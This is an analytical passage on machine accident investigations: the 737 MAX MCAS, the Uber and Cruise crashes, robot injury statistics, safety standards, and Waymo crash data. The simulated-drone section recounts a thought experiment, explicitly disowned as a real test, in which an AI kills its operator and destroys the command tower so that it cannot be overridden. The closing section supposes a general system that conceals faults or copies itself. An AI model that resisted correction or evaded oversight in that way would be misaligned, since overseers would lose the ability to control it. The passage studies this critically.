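N1.6 appeared safer than N1.5, but N1.7 appeared less safe than N1.6, so comparing only two versions can suggest a misleading trend. The comparisons are also imperfect because N1.5 and N1.6 started from different random conditions. Establishing a trend would require testing several generations from one developer on the same tasks, with the same instructions and the same access to the machine.

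## Accident investigations and safety records of deployed machines

Accident investigators have to work out what happened when a machine met an obstacle nobody had planned for, unlike laboratory researchers, who choose the obstacle themselves. The investigators often work from data that the machine recorded several times a second. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, flight software repeatedly undid the pilots' corrections. In crashes involving an Uber test car and a Cruise robotaxi, the software failed to recognise a person in front of the car or underneath it. These two kinds of failure have different causes and need different remedies, although both can look from the outside like a machine forcing its way past an obstacle.

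### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. In some rare manoeuvres, such as the approach to a stall, they make the pilot's control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. This narrow system activates only in manual flight with the flaps up, when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) is too high.

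The original version took its reading from a single sensor. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), describes what happened when that sensor wrongly kept reporting a high angle:

1. MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees, which takes about nine seconds.
2. A pilot pressed the electric trim switch on the control wheel, which overrode MCAS and moved the stabiliser back.
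3. The pilot released the switch, which reset MCAS.
4. Five seconds later, MCAS commanded nose-down trim again.

This cycle could repeat for as long as the faulty reading lasted. Each command moved the stabiliser a fixed amount from its current position, so the limit of 2.5 degrees applied to each command and not to the total. If the pilot reversed only 1.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser would be 4 degrees out of position after four rounds. After enough of these commands, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the control column.

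MCAS received a clear signal when a pilot trimmed the other way, but Boeing had programmed it to start again when that signal ended. It therefore overrode the pilot's correction, and better recognition of people would not have prevented this. Unlike a controller with integral action, it didn't push harder the longer the pilot resisted.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed near Jakarta in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Fortune (2018) reported that the trim system moved more than 30 times during the flight. The pilots repeatedly countered it, but apparently less strongly in the last 30 seconds or so. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Pilots could stop MCAS for good with cut-out switches that disconnect the stabiliser's motor. The crew on the Lion Air plane's previous flight faced the same fault, used those switches and landed safely at their destination.

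In the redesign, MCAS compares readings from the plane's two sensors and does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle rises too high, and the trim switch no longer resets it. It also can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the column alone. Boeing made MCAS safer mainly by reducing its authority and its dependence on one sensor, without giving it more information about what pilots want.

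Investigators found many other causes. A repairer had miscalibrated the Lion Air plane's replacement sensor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Boeing had assumed that crews would respond correctly to a malfunction within three seconds, and had never tested repeated activations in a simulator. Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes other factors from the Indonesian report, including missing entries in the maintenance log and the crew's handling of the emergency. One investigator said the crash required all nine factors listed in the report.

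The causes of the Ethiopian crash are more disputed. The US accident investigator, the NTSB (2023), agreed with the Ethiopian investigators about the role of MCAS, but not about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian investigators blamed electrical faults, whereas the NTSB thought a bird had probably knocked off the sensor's vane. The NTSB also said the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to how the crew performed.

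Human error and bad design are compatible explanations for the 737 Max. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, an unsigned analysis, argues that the original design broke a rule that an airliner must be able to fly on safely after any single failure without exceptional skill or strength from its pilots.

### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the software's classifications of the woman:

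| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
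| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The car detected her throughout, but each time the software changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore couldn't calculate that she was moving steadily across the road. Instead, it based its predictions on how objects of that type usually move, so it predicted that vehicles and bicycles would generally follow their lane and treated unknown objects as stationary.

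The software also assigned no goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still have predicted from her speed and direction that she would cross if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. The missing goal was a serious design gap, but the repeated reclassification probably mattered more in this case.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking to let the system check the hazard or the operator take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. By then hard braking couldn't prevent it, so the car sounded an alert, began to slow down gently, and hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

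A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would have hit the woman even without the one-second delay. It was about 22 metres from her when the delay began. The software limited how quickly braking could build up, so braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Full braking applied at once could have stopped the car in about 21 metres on that road. If the software had begun braking 2.6 seconds before impact, the car would have stopped several metres short of her even with the software's limits.

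In this crash, the software failed to recognise a person and to predict where she was going. By 1.5 seconds before impact, it had planned to steer round the woman rather than push through, and it kept that plan until there was no longer room. Nobody tried to correct the car until the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the software did not override that correction but disengaged, as it was designed to.

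The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking. It later made them available again while its own software was driving, and changed that software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it.

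### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact sent her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, uses two reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next:

1. The software misread the collision as an impact on the side of the car. It therefore began to pull over, when it should have made an emergency stop.
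2. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off again with the woman underneath.
3. Her body resisted the movement, and the left front wheel spun.
4. The wheel slip put the car into a restricted mode, which slowed it to a stop. It had dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

The car was pulling over to reach what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The woman's body obstructed this manoeuvre, and the software registered the resistance only as a loss of traction. At first the motor worked against her, as the delivery robot's motor does when an arm slows its wheels. A rule about wheel slip then stopped the car, which might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. Designers can therefore protect people a machine has not recognised by making it stop when its movement doesn't match its commands.

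Like the Uber crash, this was a failure to recognise a person. The woman's legs were visible to one of the car's cameras throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify them. Remote assistance staff connected to the car when it was already pulling over, so they could not correct it beforehand. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed their permission to move again.

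Cruise says that a map error contributed to the pullover, because the software did not register that the car was already in the outermost lane. It also maintains that the first impact was unavoidable, but Koopman cites a finding in the commissioned technical report that braking when the woman entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have avoided contact. The car had also accelerated towards her earlier, while she was crossing its lane against the signal, because it predicted that she would be clear in time. It then predicted paths for her and the other driver that were consistent with a collision, but did not account for that possibility.

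Cruise recalled the software. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly on the grounds that the company had not disclosed the dragging when it met officials the next morning.

### The simulated drone

No machine in these accidents worked out that a person was interfering with its goal and then attacked that person. The best-known story of this kind concerns a simulated US Air Force drone. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator for refusing permission for a strike. After training penalised killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to send it commands.

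The story spread widely as an account of a real simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken, that the story was a thought experiment, and that the Air Force had never run such a test. He still considered the outcome plausible. The story is a variation on Russell's coffee robot, with a tower in place of the off switch, and it provides no experimental evidence that a drone would behave this way.

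### Counting deaths and injuries

Investigators can explain how a mechanism caused an accident and which change would have prevented it. But they can't tell from the investigation how often the mechanism operates, because they usually begin with a serious accident. The fault on the Lion Air plane had already appeared on a flight that landed safely, and few people would have heard of it if the next flight had not crashed. The crash report would look much the same whether pilots counter such a fault ten times or ten thousand times for every crash.

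Controlled tests can fill some of the gaps in accident records. Rasmussen and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, ran 18 models of robotic lawnmower into dead hedgehogs. None of the mowers detected a hedgehog without touching it, and none detected young hedgehogs weighing less than 200 grams. Some models caused severe damage, while others consistently caused none. Pivoting blades, plates that shield the blades from below and front-wheel drive were all associated with less harm.

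The safer mowers didn't have to be any better at recognising hedgehogs, because mechanical design could prevent most of the damage. The tests used dead hedgehogs, which can't run away or curl up as live ones might. They also measured harm per collision, not how many hedgehogs mowers hit in a night.

Records of industrial robots count injuries but not near misses or hours of exposure. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched descriptions of workplace deaths for words such as "robot" and "driverless", and found 41 robot-related deaths in 26 years. In 78% of them, the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power. Most of the robots (83%) were fixed in place. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance, often while a worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

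These maintenance deaths are the closest thing in the records to accidents during correction, because a worker clearing a jam is trying to get the machine working properly again. Layne describes a worker who was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it reactivated and crushed them. By clearing the debris, the worker may have removed the obstacle that had stopped the forklift. In the first robot-related death in the United States, in 1979, a robot arm struck a worker and continued its task, and 30 minutes passed before anyone found him. Neither death required the machine to treat the worker as an opponent. The usual protection is to cut the power and lock it off before anyone enters.

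The number of deaths stayed at seven to nine in each period of about five years, while worldwide installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 a year. Each robot may have become safer, but the death count covers only the United States. The share of death reports that mentioned maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the study to 73% in the second. Some of this rise may come from longer descriptions, because investigators had much more space in the database from 2011.

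Less serious injuries are far more common. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims, of which 85% involved only medical care or at most seven days off work. Claims fell by 51% over the period. About a fifth of the claims came from overexertion, such as lifting parts into a robot, and not from a robot hitting anyone. In another case, a worker reached under a driverless vehicle for a safety switch, and the wheel moved and ran over his hand.

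Three-quarters of the Ohio claims involved robot arms in applications the researchers classed as collaborative. Workers may spend much more time near these robots than near caged ones. We can't tell which type is more dangerous without knowing the number of robots or the hours worked beside them.

Other records have the same limitation. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents in Korea from 2009 to 2019 in which robots injured operators, over 95% of them in manufacturing. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* covers 77 severe accidents in the United States from 2015 to 2022. It recommends collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs and extremities, since a system designed to detect whole bodies may miss a hand.

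### Limits on force, speed and distance

The simplest protection for people near a robot is a fence that stops the machine when someone opens the gate. Robots that share a space with people need other methods. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, lists three: hand guiding (a person moves the robot directly), power and force limiting, and speed and separation monitoring.

*Power and force limiting* allows contact but keeps the force too low to injure someone. The international specification ISO/TS 15066 set limits for different parts of the body, including 140 newtons at the chest and 65 at the face for a person trapped against something. The cart that pinned someone against a wall would have passed the chest limit after 26 seconds with its 500-newton motor, but could not have reached it with the 15-newton one.

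A force limit works even if the robot has not detected anyone, but a knife held by the robot can cut at a force that would be harmless from a padded surface. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes tests in which the German Aerospace Center used a robot arm to drive sharp tools into lamb tissue and artificial skin. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deeply.

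*Speed and separation monitoring* is designed to stop the robot before it touches a person. Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. In that time the person covers 64 centimetres and the arm covers 25, so the robot must start to react when they are at least 89 centimetres apart, plus a margin for sensor errors. If the arm moves twice as fast with the same brakes, the distance rises to 192 centimetres. Halving the arm's speed also cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, which reduces the harm if the system fails.

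This method depends on detecting the person, and a robot using it has to stop more often when people are nearby. Both methods can make a machine with a narrow goal much safer without a model of what people intend, though neither lets it determine what a person pushing on it wants.

The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has one part on the robot itself and another on the complete installation. According to ANSI, the US standards body, the 2025 edition of the first part clarifies the requirements for safety functions and adds requirements for cybersecurity. It also divides robots into two classes and specifies how to measure the maximum force of those in the first class. IBF Solutions says the old requirements were the same for every industrial robot, whatever its size. The first class now covers very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and the requirements for their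 control systems are lighter. Most industrial robots should fall into the second class.

The revision also moves the material on collaborative robots from ISO/TS 15066 into the main standard, so safety requirements now depend partly on how much force a robot can exert and how people will work with it. The cybersecurity requirements matter because a speed or force limit set in software offers little protection if an intruder can change it.

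Humanoid robots don't fit easily into these rules. A fixed arm can usually stop safely by cutting its power and applying its brakes, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on the person it stopped to avoid. Its balance controller also has to resist pushes, so a force limit low enough for safe contact could leave it too weak to stay upright. ISO has begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance. Such a standard will have to define a safe stop that doesn't rely on just cutting power.

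### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Driverless cars provide the strongest evidence against a simple link between capability and danger. They can sense, predict and plan far better than a lawnmower, and they have enough mass and speed to kill. Their records also include miles driven, a good measure of exposure that the industrial records lack.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) studied crashes over 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and compared the crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. The Waymo cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries. It would take a large error in the comparison to account for these differences.

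The results should still be read with caution, partly because the researchers worked for Waymo. They also had to estimate how many minor crashes were missing from the police reports used for the human figures. Human drivers include people who are drunk or driving old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be a tougher comparison. The study covers too few miles to settle whether the cars cause fewer deaths. At the American rate of roughly 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles, fewer than one death would be expected in 56.7 million miles.

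A fleet's average crash rate can also hide a specific weakness, such as failing to obey a particular signal to stop, even when that rate is far lower than human drivers'. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability, because Waymo also chose where its cars drove, mapped the streets and had staff to help remotely. It also doesn't compare a more capable car with a less capable one. But it does show that a highly capable and physically powerful machine can injure fewer people than the humans it replaces, although the Uber and Cruise crashes alone could easily have suggested the opposite.

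### Whether narrow failures stay limited

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who collects reports of AI failures, argues that failures of narrow systems are only moderately serious, like those in ordinary cybersecurity, but that a single failure of a superintelligent system could be a catastrophe with no chance of recovery. He also predicts that failures will become more frequent and more serious.

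The accident records fit part of the claim that the risk grows with capability. MCAS could not disconnect the cut-out switches, conceal its fault or copy itself to other aircraft. The Cruise car could not prevent California from suspending its permits. In each case the failure was limited to what one machine could physically do, and people could eventually withdraw the machines from use. A general system that could interfere with those responses might not be so limited, but none of these accidents involved one, so the records can't test that part of the claim.

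MCAS was far less capable than the software in the Uber or Cruise car and could do little except tilt a stabiliser, but its failures killed 346 people, many more than the failures of the other two systems. It could move a control surface with enough force over the plane's flight to bring down a full airliner.

The risk also depends on how many machines run the same software. Every 737 MAX had the same software, so one design error put the whole fleet at risk. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a revised emergency procedure, and the planes kept flying while Boeing worked on the software. The Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed 132 days after the Lion Air plane, and the FAA grounded the fleet three days later.
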